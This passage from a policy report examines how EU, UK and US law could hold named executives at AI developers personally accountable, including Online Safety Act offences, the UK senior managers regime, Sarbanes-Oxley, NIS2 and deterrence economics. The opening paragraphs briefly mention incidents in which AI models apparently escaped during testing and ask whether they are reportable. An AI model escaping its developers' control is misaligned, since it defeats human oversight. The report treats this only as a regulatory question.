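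All this applies only if the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, and Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this puts both companies' tests outside the Commission's authority. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 gives them some support, since it requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from the "development" of a model as well as its use. GPT-5.6 Sol was apparently already on the market, so the exemption is harder to apply to it than to the unreleased model.

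Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An escape involving only an unreleased model would be the hardest case for the Commission. The developer's Framework might make its head of research responsible for the response, but the Commission might have no power to fine the company if that person did nothing.

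## When can a named manager be prosecuted under the UK Online Safety Act?

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, a named manager can be prosecuted for failing to make sure that the company properly answers a demand for information from Ofcom, the communications regulator. The manager does not commit a crime merely because someone is harmed on the company's service. The Act regulates online platforms, search services and pornography sites, so it covers AI developers only where their products work as one of these.

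### From the notice to the crime

Section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for its online safety work. It does so in an information notice, which must describe the information, explain why Ofcom wants it and set a deadline. Ofcom can also require a company to produce new information, for example by running a test. The company must comply, and its answers must be accurate in all material respects.

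Under section 103, Ofcom may also require the company to name a senior manager in its response. The company chooses the manager, who must be senior enough and have enough control over the response to ensure that the company responds properly. The company must tell the manager they have been named, and Ofcom's notice must explain what could happen to them if the company fails to comply.

A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in deciding how the company's "relevant activities" are managed or organised, or in managing or organising them. Relevant activities are those that concern the company's compliance with the Act for the service in question. A compliance director with a team of four would probably qualify, but even a powerful head of research would not if they had no part in that work.

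The named manager can be prosecuted only if the company commits an offence under section 109. The company commits one by failing to comply with Ofcom's information notice, knowingly or recklessly giving false information, encrypting information so that Ofcom can't understand it, or suppressing, destroying or altering information Ofcom asked for. The manager then commits a corresponding offence under section 110 if they failed to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent the company's offence.

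Under section 110, a manager whose company fails to comply with Ofcom's request for information can be fined but not imprisoned. The fine has no upper limit in England and Wales. If the company provides false or encrypted information, or destroys information, the manager can be imprisoned for up to two years, fined or both.

The Act does not define "reasonable steps", a test that British financial regulators also use. Such steps would probably include finding out who holds the information, checking the draft answer and going to the chief executive if a colleague refuses to help.

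The company has a defence to non-compliance if it could not reasonably have met the deadline and has since taken all reasonable steps to comply. The named manager has separate defences:

- for non-compliance, that they were a senior manager for too short a time after the notice to be expected to prevent it
- for false, encrypted or destroyed information, that they were not a senior manager when it happened
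- for any of the offences, that they did not know the company had named them

A manager who relies on one of these defences needs only enough evidence to raise the issue. Under section 201 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, prosecutors must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

### A fine or a prosecution

Prosecution for plain non-compliance is possible only after the company misses the deadline for steps Ofcom has ordered it to take. Ofcom must first send the company a provisional notice of contravention, and then a confirmation decision, its final ruling, which orders those steps. Even then, nobody can prosecute if Ofcom has already fined the company for the same failure, or if a court has restricted the service because of it.

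Prosecutors can act sooner over false, encrypted or destroyed information, because these preliminary steps do not apply. But once Ofcom has penalised the company for any of the four offences, section 199 bars a prosecution of the named manager for failing to prevent it. Ofcom therefore has to choose between fining the company and leaving the manager open to prosecution. The bar refers only to section 110, so it might not protect another executive who had agreed to a false answer.

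During an investigation, Ofcom can also require current and former officers and employees to attend an interview. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse, or who knowingly or recklessly gives a false answer, can be fined, whether or not the company has named them.

### The two other routes to personal liability

Section 202 is the broadest basis for prosecuting a manager. If a company commits an offence under the Act with the "consent or connivance" of one of its officers, or because of an officer's neglect, the officer is guilty too. Connivance roughly means knowing about something and letting it happen. Officers include directors, managers and company secretaries, and they can be liable without being named in advance. The section does not apply to the Act's separate offences about harmful messages.

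The other route concerns child safety. Under section 138 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a company commits an offence if it fails, without reasonable excuse, to take certain steps that Ofcom has ordered in a confirmation decision. The order must concern child sexual exploitation and abuse, or particular duties to protect children from harmful material such as pornography. Those duties apply to platforms where users share content and to sites that publish their own pornography. Section 138 does not cover the separate duties of search services to protect children. To convict an executive, prosecutors must also prove consent, connivance or neglect under section 202.

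| Route | What the company did | Who is at risk | What the individual did | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 110 | Failed to answer a notice, or gave false, encrypted or destroyed information | The manager it named | Failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this | A fine for non-compliance; two years in prison for the rest |
| Section 138 with section 202 | Disobeyed an order on child safety | Any officer | Consented, connived or was neglectful | Two years in prison |
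| Section 202 with another offence | Committed that offence, such as lying to Ofcom | Any officer | Consented, connived or was neglectful | The same as for that offence |

If a social network fails to protect children from posts that encourage suicide, Ofcom can fine the provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The provider's managers do not commit a crime through that failure alone, but they could be prosecuted if the company then disobeys an order about it or lies when Ofcom asks what happened. The law firm RPC wrote in *Criminal Liability for Senior Managers under the Online Safety Act* (2023) that the Act does not introduce "wholesale criminal liability" for directors.

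### How Parliament widened the offences

The first draft of the bill, in 2021, did not immediately make managers liable to prosecution. The UK government's *Online Safety Bill* memorandum described only a "deferred power" for a minister to introduce offences for named managers whose companies failed to comply with Ofcom's information requests. In December 2021, a parliamentary committee chaired by the Conservative MP Damian Collins called for a much broader offence, covering repeated and systemic failures that put users at risk of serious harm. The government did not accept that, but the bill it introduced in March 2022 created the information offences directly instead of leaving them to a minister.

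The pressure returned in January 2023, when Conservative backbenchers led by Miriam Cates and Sir Bill Cash threatened to defeat the government unless managers could face prison for breaches of the child safety duties. The children's charity NSPCC campaigned for the change, and Labour also backed tougher personal liability. Industry and free-speech groups objected that managers who feared prison would have their companies delete lawful material.

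The government conceded on 17 January but added a condition that a manager could be prosecuted only after the company had disobeyed an order from Ofcom, so managers would be warned before they could commit a crime. Osborne Clarke's *UK Online Safety Bill to have more teeth* compares the proposal with an Irish online safety law of 2022, which already used the same test of consent, connivance or neglect.

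In May 2023, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that the government had moved "quite a long way" on senior manager liability but that there was "still a bit of fog" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The bill became law that October, and the information offences came into force on 10 January 2024.

### The company chooses who is at risk

While the bill was before the Lords, the barrister Clare Sibson objected in *The Online Safety Bill* (2023) that the naming power was "highly unusual – unique, even" because it lets a private company decide in advance which employee could face prosecution. Elsewhere in English law, Parliament defines who can be guilty of an offence, and public prosecutors decide whom to charge. Here, the company under investigation makes much of that decision, and it may prefer to name someone expendable.

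The named person has no right to object. Sibson suggested some managers might resign or take sick leave. Sibson also thought the rule protecting managers once their company has been fined could make matters worse, because it sets the company's interests against the manager's. A company choosing between its own fine and a case against an employee might not try very hard to protect the employee.

A large company with offices around the world may have no single person who controls both the answer to the notice and the work it concerns. Sibson thought such a company might truthfully reply that it has no suitable manager.

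The best reply to the scapegoating argument is that a manager with little power has few reasonable steps to take. If a junior compliance manager asks for the data, is refused and reports this to the chief executive, a court would probably not expect much more. Senior executives also remain liable under section 202, so naming a subordinate does not protect them.

Sibson used section 202 (then clause 178) to argue that the naming power was unnecessary, because the bill already covered more people than the company could name. But section 202 applies only after an offence, when prosecutors must work out who consented or was neglectful. A manager who knows from the start that they are responsible for the answer has a reason to pursue it before the deadline. It is harder to say whether this benefit justifies letting the company choose the manager, and Ofcom could have gained most of it by making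 the choice itself.

In its response to Ofcom's consultation on the information powers, Meta objected that Ofcom might demand information that a company had already explained it could not generate, exposing the company to criminal liability. The defence for companies that could not reasonably comply should cover most such cases, but a company would still be better off not receiving the demand.

### Ofcom's use of the powers

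There is no public record of a manager being charged or convicted under these sections as of early December 2026. It is less clear whether any company has had to name a manager, because Ofcom does not routinely publish its notices or the replies to them.

In February 2026, the government was asked how many companies had been prosecuted under the Act. Its answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2026), gave no figure for prosecutions and covered only investigations into 94 sites and eight fines on five providers.

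The number of fines has since risen quickly. By 6 October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). Only two providers had paid their fines, which totalled £135,000.

Some of these fines were for ignoring information notices. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £30,000 for not responding to a notice and £700,000 for lacking age checks. *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running record by the law firm Reed Smith, identifies the site as Xgroovy and adds that it faced a further £200 a day until it responded or until 3 November. If the notice had required Xgroovy to name a manager, the £30,000 fine would have ruled out prosecuting that manager for the same failure.

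Ofcom has also fined companies for inaccurate answers. Its *How to comply with the Online Safety Act* (2024) cites fines of £1.875 million for TikTok and £1.05 million for the provider of OnlyFans. Ofcom imposed both under older rules for video-sharing platforms, which did not include section 110, so they don't show how it would treat a named manager.

Ofcom's general approach makes early prosecutions unlikely. Its *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* commits it to seeking the "least intrusive" methods that achieve its aims. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former minister who worked on the original proposals, criticised Ofcom's enforcement in general, rather than its treatment of managers, when he told the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) inquiry that the Act allows more action than Ofcom is prepared to take.

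Ofcom also has limited resources for legal fights. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's hearing *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that Meta had sued Ofcom three times, and that two Ofcom lawyers were in court that week against 50 from Meta, TikTok and X. These companies would probably fight a criminal case against one of their executives even harder.

### 4chan and companies abroad

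The naming power may not work against the companies least willing to cooperate, as the case of the American message board 4chan shows. In June 2025, Ofcom emailed 4chan a notice asking for its worldwide revenue, which it needed to calculate a possible fine. It copied in the site's advertising, press and business addresses and opened with "Dear Sir / Madam". The published text, *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information* (2025), warns of criminal offences and says Ofcom expects an appropriate senior manager to sign off the response, but it does not require 4chan to name anyone.

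In October 2025, Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to respond to this notice and an earlier one. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a US federal court, disputing the regulator's authority over an American company.

Requiring a company to name a manager makes little difference if the company ignores the notice, because section 110 applies only to a person named "in a response to that notice". The offence works best when a company names someone and then answers badly. To prosecute an individual at a company that does not respond, prosecutors would have to use section 202, identify an officer and prove that the officer consented, connived or was neglectful.

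Finding that officer may be difficult. Griffiths reports that some providers incorporate in places that require little disclosure to the company register, and that Ofcom often has to work with foreign police and private specialists to identify people and assets.

Bringing the officer to Britain could be harder still. The UK and the United States normally extradite people only for conduct that both countries can punish with at least a year in prison. Plain non-compliance carries only a fine, so it would not qualify. Lying to Ofcom carries up to two years, but an American court would need to find a matching American crime. An executive who regularly travels to London, or whose company has a large British office, has more reason to worry.

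In the same letter, Griffiths suggested several ways to strengthen Ofcom's powers. Most would make it easier to get court orders that cut off a site's income or block it in the UK, including when a company has not paid a fine. None would widen the liability of managers, which suggests that Ofcom sees restricting access to the British market as a more effective way to put pressure on companies abroad.

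### Which AI products the Act covers

Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on how the chatbot works. Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a "user-to-user service" as one where users may encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. A chatbot that shows its answers only to the person who asked does not fit that definition. But a service that lets people share chatbots they have made would usually fit, and a chatbot that searches several websites can count as a search service. The Act also requires age checks on sites that publish their own pornography, including AI-generated images.

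Ofcom investigated the social network X after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexualised images of real people. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) gave an update in October. The Online Safety Act covers X because its users can see what others post there. It is less clear whether the Act would cover a private conversation with Grok in its own app.

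In February 2026, the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April, amends the Online Safety Act in several ways and creates new digital offences, according to Lexis+. The position of chatbots was still unsettled in October, when Reed Smith reports that Ofcom decided not to recommend adding chatbot content to the list of material harmful to children, because new legislation might cover that content.

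If legislators add chatbots as a separate category, they will also need to check section 109, which currently limits the offences to notices about user-to-user services, search services and pornography sites. Unless they amend it, Ofcom could have new duties to enforce against chatbots but no criminal sanction for a provider that lied about its chatbot.

The Act's stated purpose is to make regulated internet services safer for people in the UK. It imposes no general duty to manage catastrophic risk. For example, it does not require a developer to test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to protect the model from theft. Since 2 November 2026, Ofcom's codes have included a written crisis protocol for some platforms, but they define a crisis as a serious threat to public safety linked to a sharp rise in illegal or harmful content.

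Ofcom's codes also include a recommendation closer to Commitment 8 of the EU Code, that each provider name a person accountable to its most senior governing body for compliance with its duties on illegal content. That person may be the obvious choice when Ofcom asks the provider to name a senior manager, but holding the role does not make them criminally liable under section 110.

### A notice to Quillmere

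Quillmere, the hypothetical developer, offers a chatbot in the UK that searches the web, so this part of its business counts as a search service. Ofcom sends it an information notice asking for all tests of whether the chatbot links users to websites that encourage suicide, and requires it to name a senior manager. Quillmere names its director of online safety compliance and tells the director that it has done so.

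The head of product has the test results but refuses to hand them over. The director complains in writing to the chief executive. When the chief executive does nothing, the director tells Ofcom which results are missing. Quillmere misses the deadline and has probably committed an offence, but the director probably hasn't, because there was little else the director could have done.

Ofcom issues a provisional notice and then a confirmation decision ordering Quillmere to supply the results. If Quillmere still refuses, Ofcom can fine it, which ends any risk to the director under section 110. If Ofcom does not fine it and prosecutors take up the case, the head of product and the chief executive are at greater risk than the director, because both could have released the results. Any of them could face at most a fine for this.

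The director's position would be much worse if Quillmere had replied that it had run no tests. Suppose the head of product approved the answer knowing it was false, and the director signed it off without asking the engineers. Quillmere would probably have committed the offence of giving false information, and the director would struggle to show that they had taken all reasonable steps. Both executives could face up to two years in prison, and prosecutors would not have to wait for a confirmation decision.

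If Quillmere instead hands over everything on time, and the results show that the chatbot sent hundreds of people to such websites, the director has committed no crime under section 110. Ofcom can investigate the company's safety failures and fine it.

The notice might not cover the finding that caused trouble at Quillmere earlier, which was that its model gives beginners real help with malware. Ofcom could ask about that finding only if it needed the answer for its online safety work. The head of product would not commit an offence under the Act merely by reading the finding and ignoring it.

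## How do finance and cybersecurity rules hold named managers to account?

Regulators could fine a senior manager at a British bank who read a serious warning and ignored it, and could ban that person from the industry. The bank would have told the regulators in advance which manager was responsible.

### The senior managers regime

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and now covers about 37,500 financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices how firms treat customers and markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The regime identifies responsible managers in four ways.

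- Prior approval. Before someone becomes, say, a bank's chief executive or chief risk officer, a regulator must be satisfied that the person is fit and proper for that post. The median decision took 41 days, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review Consultation Paper* (2025).
- Prescribed responsibilities. The regulators publish a list of tasks, such as managing the firm's defences against financial crime. The firm must give each one that applies to it to a senior manager, normally the most senior person who runs that area.
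- A statement of responsibilities. Each senior manager has a document setting out what they are responsible for, and the regulator holds a copy. Banks and the larger firms also keep a map that shows how the statements fit together.
- The duty of responsibility. If the firm breaks a rule in an area that a senior manager runs, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

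The regulator has to prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps. A 2013 act of Parliament would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but a 2016 act moved the burden of proof to the regulator.

The regime also sets conduct rules for most staff and requires firms to certify each year that certain employees below senior level are fit for their jobs. Firms can decide how to organise themselves, and the FCA notes that they need approval only for functions that someone at the firm performs. Measure 8.1 of the EU Code gives companies similar freedom, but a British bank must then give its regulator the name of the person it chose.

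Some firms and trade bodies wanted a new senior role responsible for artificial intelligence. The FCA decided in 2025 that it did not need new rules of this kind, so the senior managers who run the relevant business are responsible for a bank's use of AI.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

A failed computer project at TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers, shows how the regime works in practice. In April 2018 TSB moved its systems to a new platform built by SABIS, the technology arm of its Spanish parent, Sabadell. The customer data transferred successfully, but online, telephone and branch services began to fail almost immediately. The disruption affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve it until December.

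Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), the published decision in his case, quotes his remit. His statement of responsibilities covered TSB's information technology and the design and management of the migration. He was also responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause "operational instability". He shared responsibility for the bank's outsourcing with another senior manager, but there was a record of how they divided it, so the PRA could tell which part was his.

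The PRA found that Abarca had failed to take reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised SABIS properly. Several services had moved to the new platform early and each had run into problems, but Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest.

Abarca also relied too much on a letter SABIS sent about two weeks before the migration. In it, SABIS said it was confident the platform would be ready and referred to assurances from its suppliers. Those assurances contained caveats, and some of SABIS's statements described good intentions rather than finished work. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically. His own statement to the bank covered SABIS's confirmation in a single paragraph, and TSB's board never received the letter.

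The PRA judged that his conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job, even though he had been instrumental in postponing the migration the previous autumn. His conduct was not dishonest, and the PRA did not find that he had acted recklessly.

It set the fine at 15% of his relevant annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, then cut it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. According to the Bank of England, TSB itself had paid the two regulators £48.65 million, nearly 600 times as much.

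The PRA relied on a conduct rule for senior managers, not on the statutory duty of responsibility, though both depend on whether the manager took reasonable steps. The same reasoning would easily apply to an AI developer. Suppose Quillmere, the hypothetical developer, had an outside firm test its malware safeguards, and the firm wrote that it "expected" them to hold. A chief risk officer who reported this as a finding, without asking which tests the firm had finished, would repeat Abarca's mistake.

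### Few cases, and a lighter regime

By 8 July 2025 the FCA had opened 98 investigations into suspected breaches of the conduct rules. They had led to eight fines on individuals, six combined with bans, and 22 investigations were still running. That is roughly one fine for every ten completed investigations. The figures cover staff at every level, but exclude penalties still open to appeal and cases the PRA brought alone, such as Abarca's.

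Enforcement against senior managers has been rarer. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) counted 32 closed FCA cases against them between 2022 and 2024, and only two in which the FCA took action. City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management amid name and shame row* reported two final notices from 68 investigations since 2017.

Several firms told the FCA that the threat of enforcement was becoming less effective. The FCA replied that the regime is not primarily an enforcement tool, because supervisors also use it in routine dealings with firms. In the FCA's consultation, 89% of respondents agreed that the regime had made it easier to hold individuals to account. Most respondents were probably regulated firms or their trade bodies, which have little reason to overstate the benefits of a rule that costs them money, but their impressions do not measure conduct.

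The government and both regulators now want to halve the burden of the regime. The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) contains the first set of changes, most of which took effect in April. One change gives firms more time to replace an absent senior manager. Previously, a stand-in could serve without approval for 12 weeks, but the firm had to get a permanent or interim replacement approved within that time. The firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the stand-in can stay until the regulator decides. The senior managers' conduct rules also apply to the stand-in.

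Firms also have up to six months to send the regulator changes to a statement of responsibilities, so its copy can now be out of date for that long. Firms must still keep a full record themselves.

Larger changes need legislation. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the government promised to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of seeking approval, and to leave the details of statements of responsibilities to the regulators' rules. The regulators published matching proposals in October 2026. These proposals would also end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The changes should take effect in the second half of 2027 if Parliament passes the bill.

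Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports that lawyers have warned that dropping approval for some roles could let in "bad apples". The FCA accepts that it may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. After ten years of experience, the British authorities are giving up some checks on who gets the job but keeping the rules on what managers must do. Notified managers will still be subject to the duty of responsibility.

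### Signed certificates under Sarbanes-Oxley

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign two certificates with every annual and quarterly report.

Under section 302, each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no materially false or misleading statement. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, have designed those controls to bring important information to their attention, and have evaluated whether the controls work. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and any fraud involving managers, and the certificate confirms this.

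An officer who signs the accounts without knowing they are wrong has not lied. But the officer also vouches for the controls meant to reveal such errors, which makes ignorance harder to use as an excuse. Many chief executives protect themselves by first asking the managers below them to sign internal certificates.

The certificate under section 906 is shorter and carries the criminal penalties. The officers state that the report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs knowing this is untrue can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 10 years. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums are $5 million and 20 years.

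Charges under section 906 are rare, and no official count appears to exist. Prosecutors more often use older fraud offences, which don't depend on the certificate. The first chief executive they charged under the section was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company whose managers had inflated its earnings by billions of dollars. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

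Civil consequences are more common. The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek fines and bans over false section 302 certificates. Under section 304, it can also make the two officers repay bonuses and profits from selling shares if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. Courts have applied this to officers who did nothing wrong themselves.

The chief executives and finance chiefs of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta sign these certificates, and Anthropic's must do so once its registration as a public company takes effect. A statement about model safety in an annual report falls under section 302 if it matters to investors. But the officers certify what the company tells investors, not whether its models are safe. Quillmere's chief executive could sign truthfully while the malware finding was still unread, as long as the report contained nothing misleading about it.

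California's vetoed SB 1047 would have extended officer certification to AI safety. The HealthSouth case suggests that the bill's most useful part was its requirement that the officer describe how they had verified compliance. Prosecutors could compare that description with what the officer actually did, whereas with only a signature they would have to prove what the officer knew.

### Cybersecurity duties under NIS2

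The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for companies in important sectors. Under Article 20, a company's management body must approve its security measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and the body's members must take cybersecurity training. Member states must make it possible to hold the body liable if the company breaks the rules on those measures.

The directive divides companies into "essential" and "important" entities, mostly by sector and size. If an essential entity ignores repeated enforcement measures, the authorities can ask for its chief executive or legal representative to be banned from managing it until it fixes the problem. Managers of important entities face no such ban. The maximum fine on the company must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is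 higher in each case.

A manager's personal risk depends on national law. Germany's version, in force since December 2025, makes managers liable to their own company for losses they culpably cause. That is a real threat if the company goes bankrupt or is sold, but otherwise the manager's colleagues decide whether the company sues.

NIS2 has no category for developers of AI models, so coverage depends on what else they do.

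| Company or activity | Covered by NIS2? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Google and Amazon | Yes, as cloud providers |
| Meta | Yes, as a social network, which makes it an important entity and not an essential one |
| A data-centre operator that serves other companies | Yes, if it is medium-sized or larger |
| A developer's own data centre, used only for its own work | Not as a data-centre service |
| A developer that sells access to its models online, such as OpenAI or Anthropic | Arguable; online software can count as a cloud service |

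A laboratory that does applied research for commercial purposes might also count as a "research organisation", another of the directive's categories. Even where NIS2 applies, it concerns the security of computer systems, so it could hold Google's management responsible for weak protection against the theft of a model, but not for what the model can do.

A 2024 Commission regulation under the directive is similar to Measure 8.1. It requires cloud providers, data-centre operators and some other digital companies to assign security responsibilities to particular roles and to separate conflicting duties. At least one person must report on security directly to the management body, so EU law already requires some developers to have a direct reporting line for security, which the Code does not require.

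### What makes a named duty enforceable

The PRA could prove its case against Abarca largely because of documents that existed before anything went wrong. TSB had recorded in a statement that he was in charge of the supplier, and the PRA had that statement, so it could concentrate on what he had done. At a company without such a record, investigators may spend months working out who was in charge while every executive points to another.

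The table compares the features that do this work.

| Feature | UK senior managers regime | Sarbanes-Oxley | NIS2 | Commitment 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written remit | Statement for each manager | The same tasks in law for every chief executive and finance chief | Tasks for the management body as a whole | Roles in the Framework |
| Who holds it | The regulator | Anyone can read the filed certificates | No general duty to file names | The AI Office, often without names |
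| Test of the individual's conduct | Reasonable steps | Knowledge, for criminal charges | Varies by country | None |
| Vacancies | Application within 12 weeks | Whoever performs the function must sign | None | None |
| Handovers | Banks and larger firms must inform the successor | None | None | None |
| Sanction on the individual | Fine or ban | Fine, prison, ban or repayment | National liability rules; temporary ban at essential entities | None |

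A rule that punishes managers for failing to take reasonable steps suits AI risk better than one that punishes them only for dangers they knew about. Executives at a developer will often not know that a model is dangerous, because nobody has run the right test, and a rule based on knowledge gives them a reason not to ask. The drawback of a reasonable-steps rule is uncertainty about which steps are enough. Banks can consult years of regulators' guidance on what a competent manager does, but specialists still disagree about how much testing a frontier model needs.

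Responsibility is most easily lost when a post is vacant or changes hands. In Britain, a firm must take reasonable steps to tell a new senior manager what they need to know for the job, including any unresolved problems. This makes it harder for the new manager to plead ignorance and gives the old one a reason to leave an honest account.

### A rewritten monitoring condition

The monitoring condition in Measure 8.1 currently calls for at least one executive who, at a large signatory, does not run research or products. With the features above, it might read:

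> The Signatory will assign systemic risk support and monitoring to one named executive, who must not run any activity that may produce systemic risk. The executive will sign a statement listing the models and tasks they cover, any task they share and with whom, and their right to see all test results and take objections directly to the oversight committee. The Signatory will send the statement to the AI Office before the executive starts, and again within ten business days of any material change. The Signatory will require the executive to take the steps that a competent person in the post could reasonably be expected to take to check safeguards before each release, and to keep a record of them. If the post becomes vacant, the Signatory will tell the AI Office and name a temporary executive who meets the same condition within five business days, and will name a permanent one within 12 weeks.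 It will not release a new model with systemic risk while nobody holds the post. The departing executive, or the Signatory if that person cannot, will give the successor a written list of unresolved findings, overdue tests and disagreements.

If Quillmere's chief risk officer resigned, the AI Office would know within days, without waiting for a whistleblower. Before its next release, Quillmere would have to name a stand-in, who would receive a list of findings from the previous officer. If the malware result was missing from that list, the Office could ask why.

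The ten-day limit in point 2 is much shorter than Britain's new six-month limit because a developer could release more than one model in six months. Point 2 says "material" because firms complained to HM Treasury that they had to update statements for trivial or temporary changes.

The rewrite leaves out prior approval. The FCA had about 2,800 applications for approval to hold senior roles waiting at the start of 2022, and reduced the backlog to about 800 by mid-2025. The AI Office's enforcement unit is small, and its time is better spent on work other than interviewing risk officers.

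The rewrite also leaves out personal fines, which only EU legislators could introduce. Point 3 therefore sets out what the company must require of the executive, and a risk officer who did nothing could lose their job or a bonus.

### What the rewrite would cost

The paperwork would cost little. EconoTimes reports that the FCA expects its October proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of their compliance costs under the British regime. The whole regime therefore costs firms roughly £430 million a year, or about £11,500 each on average. This average covers both global banks and tiny brokers, and it includes the cost of certification, which the rewrite doesn't have.

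A frontier developer would pay more because its lawyers are expensive and its work changes quickly. If the statement, updates, records and handovers took 150 hours a year at €500 an hour, Quillmere would spend €75,000 a year, and 15 such companies would spend a little over €1.1 million. These figures are illustrative, but even ten times as much would be small compared with the cost of training one model. The executive's salary is not an extra cost, since a large company already needs such a person to meet the existing condition.

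The freeze on releases could cost far more. Suppose Quillmere has an annual turnover of €20 billion and a new model would raise it by 5%. Each day of delay would cost about €2.7 million in sales, or €38 million over two weeks. Quillmere could avoid nearly all of this by keeping a qualified deputy ready, which the rule is partly meant to encourage. It might also appoint its general counsel for two weeks, release the model and claim to have complied. The AI Office could use point 3 to argue against this, but might not succeed.

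The effect on recruitment is harder to estimate. Several firms told the Treasury that Britain's regime deters foreign candidates for senior posts, particularly Americans, and most people qualified to monitor risk at a frontier developer work in the United States. The rewrite has no personal fines, so it should deter fewer of them, but a signed statement in a regulator's files could still be used against its author in a lawsuit. Some respondents to the FCA also thought that individual accountability encouraged managers to protect themselves instead of working together. At Quillmere, the risk officer might write careful memos for the record and stop talking frankly with the head of research.

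The most serious drawback might be that fewer companies would sign the voluntary code. The freeze in point 4 is the part most likely to drive them away, so if the drafters had to give something up, they could drop the freeze and keep the five-day notice. The AI Office would then at least know before a release that nobody was checking it.

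## Do fines on companies or sanctions on individuals deter better?

Economists usually treat deterrence as a comparison between two sums. If p is the probability of a penalty, F is its size and G is what the company gains from a breach, the company obeys the law when

p × F > G

The idea owes much to Becker (1974), who assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from any other use of their time and resources.

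Quillmere, the hypothetical developer, has a turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine under the AI Act is €600 million. Suppose it could gain €200 million by releasing a model before anyone has checked the safeguards against malware, and it estimates a 10% chance of being fined. Even if the Commission would set any fine at the maximum, the expected fine is €60 million, so Quillmere comes out €140 million ahead on average.

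To deter Quillmere, the fine would have to exceed €2 billion, or the probability of being fined would have to exceed one in three. These changes are equivalent in the formula, but Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe probability matters more. The probability is also the only part the AI Office can influence, because raising the ceiling on fines takes legislation. A written allocation of responsibility raises the probability by making a breach easier to find and prove.

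The formula leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and a forced withdrawal of the model. These would change the result for Quillmere only if they added more than €1.4 billion to the cost of getting caught.

### The limits of company fines

A company can't pay more than it has. *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) calls this the "deterrence trap". Suppose a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8% risk of getting caught. Only a fine of at least $12.5 million would deter it, and it couldn't pay that much. The harm from an AI model that helped someone build a biological weapon could exceed the value of almost any developer, so the trap could apply even to companies as rich as Alphabet.

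Quillmere's problem is the legal ceiling on fines, which keeps them too low to deter, just as an individual's limited assets can. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) argue that prison may be a second-best alternative in either case. They would not use it where fines work, because prison costs society more.

Coffee also objected to relying on company fines because managers make the decisions, and their interests differ from the company's. Suppose a crime carries a 40% risk of getting caught, which is too high for the company, but a middle manager who obeys the law has a 50% chance of losing their job for missing a profit target. The crime may still be the safer choice for that manager. Coffee thought most corporate crime happened at lower and middle levels, under pressure to meet targets set by senior managers, and that staff edited bad news before reporting it to them.

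### An executive with a bonus

Suppose Quillmere's head of product decides the release date, earns €3 million a year and receives an extra €1 million if the model ships early. If they care only about money and the bonus can't be taken back once paid, they will wait only if the expected personal cost of shipping early exceeds €1 million.

| Personal sanction | Cost to the executive | Probability | Expected cost | Decision |
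|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | n/a | €0 | Release |
| Fine of 15% of a year's pay | €450,000 | 10% | €45,000 | Release |
| Five-year ban from senior posts | €15 million | 10% | €1.5 million | Wait |
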